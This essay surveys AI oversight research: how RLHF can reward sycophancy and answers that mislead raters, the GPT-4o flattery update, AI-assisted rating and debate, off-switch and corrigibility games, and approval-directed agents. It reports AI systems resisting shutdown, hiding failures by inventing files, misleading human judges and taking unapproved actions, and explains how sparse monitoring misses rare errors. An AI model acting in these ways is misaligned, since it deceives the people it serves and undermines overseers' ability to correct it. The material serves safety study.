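Ten hypothetical raters compare two versions of a program. Nine prefer version A because it is shorter and easier to read. The tenth prefers version B after noticing that A would let an attacker read users' passwords. The raters' odds are therefore 9 to 1 in favour of A. If the starting model finds both versions equally likely, after training it writes B, the safe version, one time in ten at β = 1 and about once in 3.5 billion attempts at β = 0.1.

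The tenth person could have stopped A at an approval gate by refusing it, but in RLHF their objection only lowers A's score slightly. This rater understands the danger, is able to act on it and wants to prevent harm, but has almost no causal power. The formula also treats a well-founded objection the same as a careless click. In practice, a comparison may have only one rater, and the objection then competes with other people's ratings of similar programs.

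Developers can't treat every disagreement as a warning, because disagreement is common. Xiao and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which people disagreed on roughly a quarter to more than a third of comparisons. Developers could instead ask raters to report suspected dangers separately, have specialists investigate the reports, and exclude any answer they confirm is dangerous. Although somebody would have to read the reports, this would give a single rater something closer to a veto.

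Better training for raters could also help if it teaches enough of them to notice the password flaw. If the share who notice it rises from 10% to 40%, the model at β = 0.1 still writes the unsafe version 98% of the time, but at 60% it writes the safe version 98% of the time.

### How training finds the raters' mistakes

Inattentive reviewers at an approval gate miss some of the harmful actions that happen to reach them. When raters' judgments train a model, their mistakes also affect what the model learns, because training favours whatever scores well. An answer can score well because it is good or because it exploits a weakness in the raters' judgment, and the score doesn't show which.

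Suppose 1% of a model's answers are wrong but so persuasive that they score higher than any correct answer. If software generates 100 answers and returns the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N, it will return one of these wrong answers 63% of the time, because that is how often the 100 include at least one. A user who received a single random answer would get one only 1% of the time, so selecting by score makes the error much more common even if the model and the raters are no worse.

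In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested this mechanism on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a wrong answer the user thought was right. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

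They then used best-of-N sampling with increasing numbers of candidates. Picking from more candidates made the chosen answer more likely to correct the user's mistake on most questions, where the reward model favoured the truth, but more likely to agree with the mistake where the reward model favoured agreement. The effect also depends on the starting model, since a model that almost never agrees with mistakes produces few such answers to choose from.

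Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, though they didn't test this. They propose lowering the score of answers that agree with a user's false belief, by just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tried it in training. It would need software that reliably detects such answers, and training could teach the model to exploit that software's mistakes.

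### Wrong answers that convinced more people

Shapira and colleagues scored answers with reward models. In an earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether answers that score well with a reward model also fool people. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers before and after RLHF.

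In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model built for this task and another with a general one based on votes from a website where users compare chatbots. In the second task, a model wrote short programs. The researchers had noticed that people usually check a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests.

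They hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Correct judgments earned more money. After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their answers more often:

| Task | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
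|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, people did worse than chance. The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. After RLHF, faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, whereas faulty programs from before RLHF usually failed the first one. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so the change wasn't due to less effort.

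The time limit mattered too. The average passage was about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and takes most people around 15 minutes to read. Someone with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument, as a hurried rater might.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and found serious problems. The software cut the passages so short during training that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models weren't given the passages, so they could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded.

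Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and full access to the passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, the model learned little, though its accuracy still didn't fall as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. They also found shortened instructions in the programming task, and suggested that a tight limit on program length might have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

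Wen and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. People did accept more of the wrong answers, but the training left the model little chance of earning rewards by being right. When a model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it, honesty may be the easier way to score well. RLHF is more likely to mislead people on tasks too hard for both the model and its raters.

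Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and another study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), suggests that the problem isn't limited to faulty training code. It reports that RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. But when tested as a shopping assistant, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading someone with literally true statements. Paltering can be harder to penalise than a false answer, because a rater who checks each statement may find nothing wrong.

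### The flattering update to ChatGPT

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, which Willison quoted at the time, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

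A user who clicks thumbs-up on an answer to their own question is rating the model, though they may not think of it that way. They also fit the description in Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, because they both wrote the question and judged the answer. The OpenAI case doesn't confirm the conjecture, because the company had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

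OpenAI's expert testers could also have stopped the release. They spent time with each new model before launch, and some said that this one felt slightly off. But automated tests gave good results, none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The model had learned to maximise user approval, among other things, and a test based on approval is unlikely to reveal that a model has become too good at winning it.

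The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, as reasons to block a launch even when user tests look good. This would give expert testers more influence over whether a model launches. They would still have to recognise the problem, and in April some had been more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy.

### Can AI help the rater?

If raters make mistakes because the work is too hard or takes too long, another AI system might help them. Researchers at Google DeepMind call this "amplified oversight". In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people and an AI rater check the factual accuracy of the same AI answers, then combined their ratings according to how confident the AI was. The combined ratings were more accurate than those from people or the AI alone.

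The human raters also had an AI assistant, which improved their accuracy. They relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and evidence, they were better at judging when to trust it. An assistant that finds evidence can help raters learn the facts they need to make a judgment, but if it gives a verdict, they may just approve it without checking.

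AI can also criticise the answer that a person is rating. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out errors in code. People working with the model wrote more thorough criticisms than people working alone, and included fewer invented problems than the model did by itself. The critic's accuracy matters because a rater who spends time on imaginary bugs may miss a real one.

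In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions from the same reading test that Wen and colleagues used. The human judges couldn't read the passages, but they saw both sides' arguments and could tell which quotations were genuine. They chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Wen and colleagues' judges had the passage but little time to read it, and no opposing model pointed out bad arguments.

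In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia and colleagues told people that an AI system was usually but not always right, and tested simple ways of helping them check its answers. None produced an overall improvement, though arguments for both answers did help people when the system was wrong. In a second experiment, people who researched an answer online became more confident in it even when it was wrong. This is a serious problem for oversight, because a conscientious rater would look things up.

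The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Rating is a decision task, so pairing a person with an AI may not produce better ratings than the AI alone. However, the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and few tested arrangements designed to divide the work well.

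DeepMind's approach combines human and AI ratings according to how confident the AI is. It relies more on human judgment where the AI is unsure, and avoids asking people to correct an AI that is usually right. But when the AI is confident and wrong, a person may never get the chance to correct it. Developers could find out how often this happens by having people check a random sample of the AI's confident ratings.

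Some critics go further and argue that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a panel of people would decide, making the panel unnecessary. But somebody would still have to check the predictions. Human values also change, and a system that recognised when people were testing it might behave differently at other times.

### How much of the training still uses human ratings

The leading companies don't publish what share of their training depends on human ratings, so no reliable public figure exists. According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, people or existing models wrote the example answers, and the rewards came from many sources, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. OpenAI didn't say how much weight each reward had.

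Human raters have probably become less central to training. Mitchell and colleagues refer to an economic shift towards AI feedback, in which one model rates another's answers, and self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. For mathematics and programming, developers can often use automatic checks, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. These checks cost little to run and aren't affected by fatigue.

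AI raters and automatic checks don't remove the underlying difficulty. An AI rater may have learned its standards from human ratings and share their biases. An automatic check covers only what its designers thought to test. Wen and colleagues used such a check as their programming reward, and the model learned to pass simple tests with programs that were still wrong. Developers could test programs more thoroughly, but no test can determine whether advice to a grieving person was kind or merely flattering.

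People still decide what to reward, write the rules that AI raters apply, and judge whether a finished model is fit for release. Fewer people make these decisions, and each decision affects more of the training. A mistaken rule can distort every rating an AI rater makes, whereas one careless human rater affects only a small share of the data.

### When careless approvals become training data

People who use AI agents at work can become raters without being hired as raters. They approve or refuse the agent's actions, and a developer could treat the approvals as signs of good work and train the next version to earn more of them. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a feedback loop. Tired or deskilled users approve actions without reading them closely. Training then favours what they approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next version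 is harder to examine critically, so its users approve even more without checking.

The developer can cause all of this unintentionally by measuring approval when it wants correct work that somebody has examined.

Anthropic's study of permission prompts gives a rough idea of how informative a tired reviewer's approvals are. Early in a session, ordinary users' odds of approving a command were about 6.6 times testers' odds of approving a dangerous one. After 50 or more prompts, they were only 1.7 times as high. The figures come from two different groups of people, so this is only an illustration. It suggests that late in a session, reviewers would still be more likely to approve a safe command than a dangerous one, but a style of explanation that doubled a dangerous command's odds of approval would make it more likely to be approved than a safe command without that explanation.

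An agent could also learn which failures people tend to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach. If users approve the result, training on their approvals would reinforce the concealment. Rewarding an agent for each step an overseer approves, instead of for the finished result, might limit this, but only if the overseer examines the steps.

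Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and give no example of a company whose agents got worse in this way. Each step is plausible, since people do approve dangerous commands and the GPT-4o update showed that training on users' reactions can contribute to harmful behaviour. Whether the steps combine into a worsening cycle depends on how much weight developers give to approvals and what else they measure.

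Developers can break this feedback loop by checking approvals before training on them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summary of its work with the full record of what it did, and checking whether its explanations become smoother or more confident as users tire. They would train on approvals only alongside an independent measure of how carefully people had reviewed the work. For example, a company could plant known errors in an agent's output and discard the approvals of anyone who had just missed one.

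## The off-switch game: when a system has reason to defer to a person

A coding agent waits at a permission prompt because its developers built it to stop there. If a more capable system found a way around the prompt, even an attentive reviewer couldn't serve as a check. Researchers have therefore asked whether a system could have a reason to defer, meaning to leave a decision to a person when it could act itself.

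The usual worry is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even a robot with no survival instinct has this reason if it can't finish its task while it is off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the requirements for solving this "shutdown problem". People must be able to turn the system off safely, the system must neither block the off switch nor force its use, and it must still do its job well the rest of the time.

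Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to make a system corrigible by adjusting its goals so that it would be indifferent to shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed making the system uncertain about what its goals should be.

### Acting, asking or switching off

The off-switch game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, could be positive or negative. It can act without asking the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Both players want the best outcome for the person, but only the person knows U. This makes it an "assistance game", in which a machine helps somebody whose goals it doesn't fully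 know. Assistance games were previously called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL.

Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over the possibilities the robot considers. If the robot defers to a person who never makes mistakes, the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is therefore either U or 0, whichever is larger:

value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

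The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be less than E[U] or 0. If the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a harmful result, deferring is strictly better than either alternative.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability p and −20 otherwise. At p = 0.6, acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person stops the action in the other 40% of cases. At p = 0.9, acting is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9, so the information in the person's answer is worth 2.

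Deferring only works if the person's answer depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the person with a bolt of lightning, which could also switch a robot off. If a coin toss decided whether the action went ahead, deferring would be worth half of E[U], or −1 at p = 0.6 and 3.5 at p = 0.9. The robot would do better to switch itself off in the first case and to act in the second. A robot therefore has reason to defer only if it treats the person's choice as evidence about what the person wants.

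*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that once a person has explicitly asked a system to stop, carrying on means disobeying them. A system that cares about respecting human preferences is therefore unlikely to be indifferent between complying and interfering with the switch. The argument has little force for a system that cares little about those preferences.

### A person who makes mistakes

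Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the action is good or harmful. Deferring is then worth 10p(1 − ε) − 20(1 − p)ε:

| p | Acting | Switching off | Deferring | Deferring is best if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14ε | about 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 − 11ε | about 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 − 10.1ε | about 0.02 |

At p = 0.6, the robot should ask almost anyone who does noticeably better than a coin toss. At p = 0.99, asking can gain the robot at most 0.2, so it is worthwhile only if the person is right at least about 98% of the time. As the robot becomes confident, it stops deferring unless the person almost never errs. This is not a malfunction. If the robot's estimates are right, the person is better off when it doesn't ask.

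Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. They also prove that if a robot is certain of a person's utility, deferring to that person is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

Their main model of human error is more forgiving than a fixed ε, because it makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. The person allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone person. At β = 5, the person errs about 12% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, and about 2% of the time when it is worth 20 or −20. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly when a robot defers to such a person. If the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, it defers as long as:

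|μ| ≤ s² / (2β)

With s = 10 and β = 5, the robot defers if it expects the action to be worth between −10 and +10. If it learns enough to halve s, that range shrinks to between −2.5 and +2.5.

Real reviewers may make one kind of mistake far more often than the other. The testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 13.6% of harmful actions. If a reviewer did the same, then at p = 0.9 asking would beat acting only if that reviewer wrongly stopped fewer than about 3% of good actions.

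A designer can make a robot more willing to defer by keeping it very uncertain about what people want, but the robot will then be worse at choosing what to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality.

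### When the possible goals are wrong

Uncertainty helps only if the robot's list of possible goals includes the right one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a game in which a robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows the risky route's value. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's code makes it count the −50 as +54.

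The faulty robot takes the risky route whatever the person orders, because it calculates that the route is worth at least 2. The true value is −50 in half of these cases, or 5% of all games, which lowers the average result by 2.5 per game. No game can gain the person more than 2, so the person loses on average. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the robot can learn from the person's orders which of its two values applies, but it rates both above shutting down and so ignores the order.

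The same error in the earlier example would turn −20 into +20. At p = 0.6, the robot would value the action at 14 instead of −2, and its estimate would stay at 10 or above even if the person refused.

Carey next considers a robot whose code forces it to obey a shutdown order. The person can now order the safe route, which a working robot follows, and shut down any robot that takes the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid the place where the off switch works if it can, and then the person loses on average again.

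Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large, even a robot with no fault shuts itself down and does no work. Designers could instead make the robot indifferent to shutdown by giving it exactly the reward it would have received for continuing. In Carey's simple version, a tiny disadvantage to avoiding the switch is then enough to keep the robot from avoiding it, but a tiny benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it.

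Testing the robot's model of the person catches only some errors. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. It watches the person repeatedly choose the good action, predicts every choice correctly and passes the test. Then it takes over and performs the bad action every time.

Carey's examples expose a weakness in relying on uncertainty for safety. People need an off switch most when the rest of the system has gone wrong, but the proof that the robot will defer assumes that its goals and starting probabilities contain no errors. The examples are invented, so they don't show how often such errors would occur.

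### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that uncertainty is also temporary. He argues that a system that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them, a problem he calls "fully updated deference." Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and records a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell.

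In the blog's example, an AI thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to the off switch. The AI takes this as strong evidence against blue paperclips, but it still can't tell which of the other two people want. If it could only guess or hand over control to people, handing over might well be better, since people know what they want. But it can also resist shutdown, find out what people want and then act on that, which it estimates is the best option.

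Suppose the robot in the off-switch game could learn U by watching people, with no loss of value, and then decide for itself. At p = 0.6, this would be worth 6, the same as deferring to a person who never errs and more than the 4.6 from deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's use of the switch is the only source of information in their game, and that with other sources, a robot might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

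This would do little harm if the robot learned the right goal. Yudkowsky worries about cases where every theory the system considers is wrong, as in the example, where people presumably want neither paperclips nor staples. More evidence can't correct the system if its rule for interpreting evidence leaves out the truth. A system that can predict where its learning will end also has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

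Russell replied that a system could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. Until the system is certain what a person will decide, it does best to announce its plan and allow a veto. This applies even if the plan is to "keep observing", which could be harmful if, for instance, the machine is blocking a railway line. He added that a slightly wrong goal might be acceptable, because people who got 99.9% of the possible benefit would probably still do far better than they would on their own.

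Yudkowsky answered that a system can stop deferring once it expects that further evidence won't be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He also expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write would settle on goals far from human values. If somebody found the right rule, the system would do what people wanted, but people still couldn't switch it off or edit the rule.

The blog's author identifies the main question as whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human goals that people can't correct. Russell's advice not to rule out the truth is sound, but Carey's sign error shows how a programmer could rule it out by accident. The 99.9% figure also depends on the assumption that a small error in the goal causes only a small loss, but Carey's error changed one sign and caused a large loss. Yudkowsky's prediction about every known learning rule is also unproven,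 and the exchange contains no general argument for it.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two further reasons why a system might not defer. It might not value learning, whereas the original result depends on the robot valuing free information. Or it might value learning but not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

In practice, developers train modern AI by rewarding good results, and according to Astral Codex Ten, this process has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about a person's goals. Russell replied that this is true only of deep learning, the method behind today's language models, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly. The objection still stands for current AI agents. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on language models resisted shutdown to complete a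 goal, even when explicitly told not to.

### More than one decision

The original game ends after one action, but a household robot might make thousands of decisions. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) considers a game with 100 rounds and two actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. It would obey in the one-round game, but here it has 99 rounds left to find something better, so it drops the proposal and stays on.

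Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this problem. The person can reject one action without switching the robot off, so an order to shut down means that no action is worth trying. A robot that trusts the person's judgment then has no reason to stay on after such an order.

Longer plans also make human mistakes more likely, which gives the robot more reason to ignore an order. Asking about one small step at a time makes each answer easier to get right, but it requires many more answers. Freedman and Gleave describe a robot that asks permission before picking up a mug or touching a cushion, and consider it practically useless. Even if the person never makes mistakes, a robot in the earlier example with p = 0.99 gains only 0.2 by asking. If the person's time spent answering is worth more than that, the robot should act without asking.

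Freedman and Gleave think behaviour that falls short of strict corrigibility can still prevent disasters. In most of their examples, when the robot fails to shut down, it pauses or asks again, and is unlikely to carry out the action the person has just rejected. Gleave would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is really unsure, provided it is well calibrated, meaning it is right as often as it expects to be. No one would check its confident mistakes, though, as with a coding agent that asks only when in doubt.

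### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an assistant has some code that will delete a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

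| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so the user agrees. The average result over all four cases is 1.

The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and can safely agree on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0. The average result rises to 1.75. But in one case out of four, the assistant runs legacy code on version 2.0, which the user would have stopped if they had known. The best strategy includes acting without permission even though both players want the same outcome and the user makes no errors of reasoning.

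If the assistant could also tell the user which code it had, the user could make the right choice every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when a system can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is one of the best strategies. But they also construct games with limited communication in which letting the system send just one more kind of message changes its best strategy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

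Giving the user more information can also reduce deference. In another version of the example, the user sees only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant always asks. When the user sees the full number, the best strategy is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking. The average result improves from 1 to 1.33, so a designer who measured only results would see progress, even though the user now controls fewer decisions.

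Part of the original conclusion still holds. The system can always defer without losing anything if the person is perfectly rational and has all the information the system has. Deferring has no benefit when the system already has all the information the person has.

### Agents that defer alone but not together

Agents that would each defer on their own may stop deferring when they work together. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control an advertising campaign. Each can launch its campaign, scrap it or ask a manager who sometimes makes mistakes. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is a weighted average of the two.

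Either agent would ask the manager if the other campaign were off. When both campaigns are possible, an agent that asks lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The first agent therefore does better by launching, whatever the second does, and the second then does better by launching too. By their own estimates, the first gets −0.10 and the second 0.10, whereas they would have got 0.39 and 0.40 if both had asked.

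If the combined value of the two campaigns were the sum of their separate values, both agents would still ask. Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents keep deferring in that case, but also that small departures from it can make them stop. A company that tests its agents one at a time could therefore miss the problem.

### Putting the off switch first

Carey preferred a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could check rigorously and that could override the rest of the system. The system would also need to have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, even if its goals were badly wrong. He thought such a design was feasible but didn't provide one.

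*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates safety from the system's main task. It proves that no single reward function can meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria for corrigibility in every situation where a system could shut down, tamper with its own reward or cause a catastrophe. The paper instead gives the system several reward functions in strict order of priority, with safety above the task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for breaking a safety rule.

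A strict rule to ask first can lower the expected value of an action. At p = 0.99, with a person who errs 10% of the time, asking is worth 8.89 and acting is worth 9.7, so the rule loses 0.81 per action if the robot's estimates are right. But if the estimates are badly wrong and the action is certain to be worth −20, asking the same person reduces the expected loss from 20 to 2. The rule is worth having if the chance of such an error is more than about 4%. The designers have to estimate that chance themselves, because a robot with the error would not detect it.

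## Systems that act on what an overseer would approve

A system that makes thousands of decisions a minute can't ask a person before each one, because nobody could answer that fast. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop RLHF, proposed that such a system predict what a person would say and act on that prediction. It would ask a real person about only a small random share of its decisions.

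### The counterfactual loop

Christiano describes the procedure in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs feedback on a decision, it tosses a biased coin that comes up heads, say, 0.001% of the time. On heads, it sends the decision and its context to a person, who can take hours to reply. On tails, it asks nobody. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if asked and acts as though the person had said it. The loop is "counterfactual" because the system usually acts on an answer the person never gave.

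Even when the system asks the overseer, the reply may arrive long after the system has acted, so the overseer can't count on stopping that action. The replies matter because they train the predictor and show how often it is wrong. The overseer therefore has about as much influence as a rater, but reviews decisions the system makes in real use.

The Atari experiment in *Trial without Error* also replaced a person with a program that imitated them, but the person's involvement ended once the program was trained. Christiano gives two reasons to keep consulting the person. Someone who is never consulted may forget how to do the job, and the predictor needs examples. A capable system might need very few examples, because it can draw on other things it knows about people. For example, someone who has heard "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would disapprove of a plan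 to drop them.

If the system rarely asks, the person also has more time to think. A company could spend a whole day on one decision, or put it to a committee, and the system would then be predicting a careful answer instead of a hurried one. Christiano suggests a test in which people deliberate at length about a sample of recorded decisions, and researchers compare how well the system and an operator working at normal speed had predicted the conclusions those people reached. He thinks the objection to automated decisions would be much weaker if the system did better. He would even accept this as an answer to the most common human-rights objections to autonomous weapons, although he worries more that such weapons make killing cheaper and less risky for whoever uses them.

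### How long an error can go unseen

Suppose a company's trading programs make 10 million decisions a day and refer one in 100,000 to a person. Reviewing those 100 decisions at four minutes each takes six hours and 40 minutes, or roughly one full-time job. Giving every decision the same attention would take about 83,000 people working eight-hour days.

Now suppose the predictor always gets one kind of decision wrong. How long the error goes unseen depends on how often that kind of decision comes up:

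| How often the error occurs | Errors per day | Average wait until one reaches a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 decision in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 days |
| 1 decision in 100,000 | 100 | 2.7 years |
| 1 decision in 1 million | 10 | 27 years |

In each case, the programs make an average of 100,000 errors before a person sees one. For the rarest kind of error, there is a less than 4% chance that anyone sees one in the first year. The person must then recognise the error, and the predictor must learn from a single example among about a million other answers.

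To find the rarest error within a month on average, the company would have to check one decision in 300, which would take about 280 full-time reviewers. It could instead ask all 100 daily questions about irreversible actions. If these made up 0.8% of actions, as Anthropic estimated for its API, and included all the errors, the average wait would fall from 27 years to 80 days, but the other 99.2% of actions would go unchecked.

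These waits apply only to errors that the predictor can't avoid with its general knowledge. Christiano is probably right that a capable system would avoid many mistakes without a direct example. The remaining mistakes would be those where its general knowledge is misleading, and if they are also rare, random checks will take a long time to find them.

### Choosing what the overseer would rate highest

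Christiano acknowledges that a counterfactual loop doesn't stop a system from cutting the person out if it has a motive to. An earlier proposal of his, described in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, is meant to remove that motive. He imagines an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead take the action it expected to have the best outcome.

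Suppose Arthur manages Hugh's investments and could hide a loss from him. If Arthur's goal were profit, hiding the loss might help, since Hugh would otherwise stop the trading. An approval-directed Arthur considers how Hugh would rate the action "hide this loss from Hugh", and Hugh would presumably rate it very low. Later profits matter only as far as they would affect Hugh's rating. The same reasoning applies to disabling an off switch. In the off-switch game, a robot defers to a person only while the person's answer is useful, but an approval-directed agent leaves the switch alone as long as Hugh would object to disabling it.

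Christiano also expects such agents to "fail gracefully". If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do careless work, and someone would soon notice. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because people would correct it if they knew.

One drawback is that Arthur takes only actions that look good to both it and Hugh. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thought were good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano replies that the Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts is hypothetical, so he can have assistants, powerful computers and as much time as he needs. Hugh could also rate very small steps, such as which line of play to explore next. Thousands of well-judged small steps might produce better chess than Hugh could play.

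Hugh's ratings also have to allow for Arthur's uncertainty. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge is safe. If Hugh rates the better choice 1 and the worse choice 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh should instead penalise unnecessary caution only slightly. If he rates waiting 0.995 when the bridge is safe, its expected rating rises to just over 0.995, and Arthur waits.

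### When the prediction is wrong

The argument against deception depends on Arthur predicting Hugh's ratings correctly. Prediction is easiest for actions that resemble ones Hugh has already rated. With unfamiliar actions Arthur has to extrapolate, and because it takes the action with the highest predicted rating, it tends to choose actions whose ratings it has overestimated.

Rare errors are enough to cause this, as they are when software picks the highest-scoring of many answers. If Arthur compares enough unfamiliar actions, it will probably overrate at least one enough to rank it above a familiar action that Hugh would have rated higher. Similarly, the Road Runner program in *Trial without Error* found a way to die in a part of the screen that its automated overseer had rarely seen.

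Christiano suggests that in high-stakes settings the overseer should sometimes make the AI consult him even when it is right about what he wants. The AI would then also consult him when it was confident but wrong. This only works if someone can define in advance which settings are high-stakes, since the AI may not recognise them.

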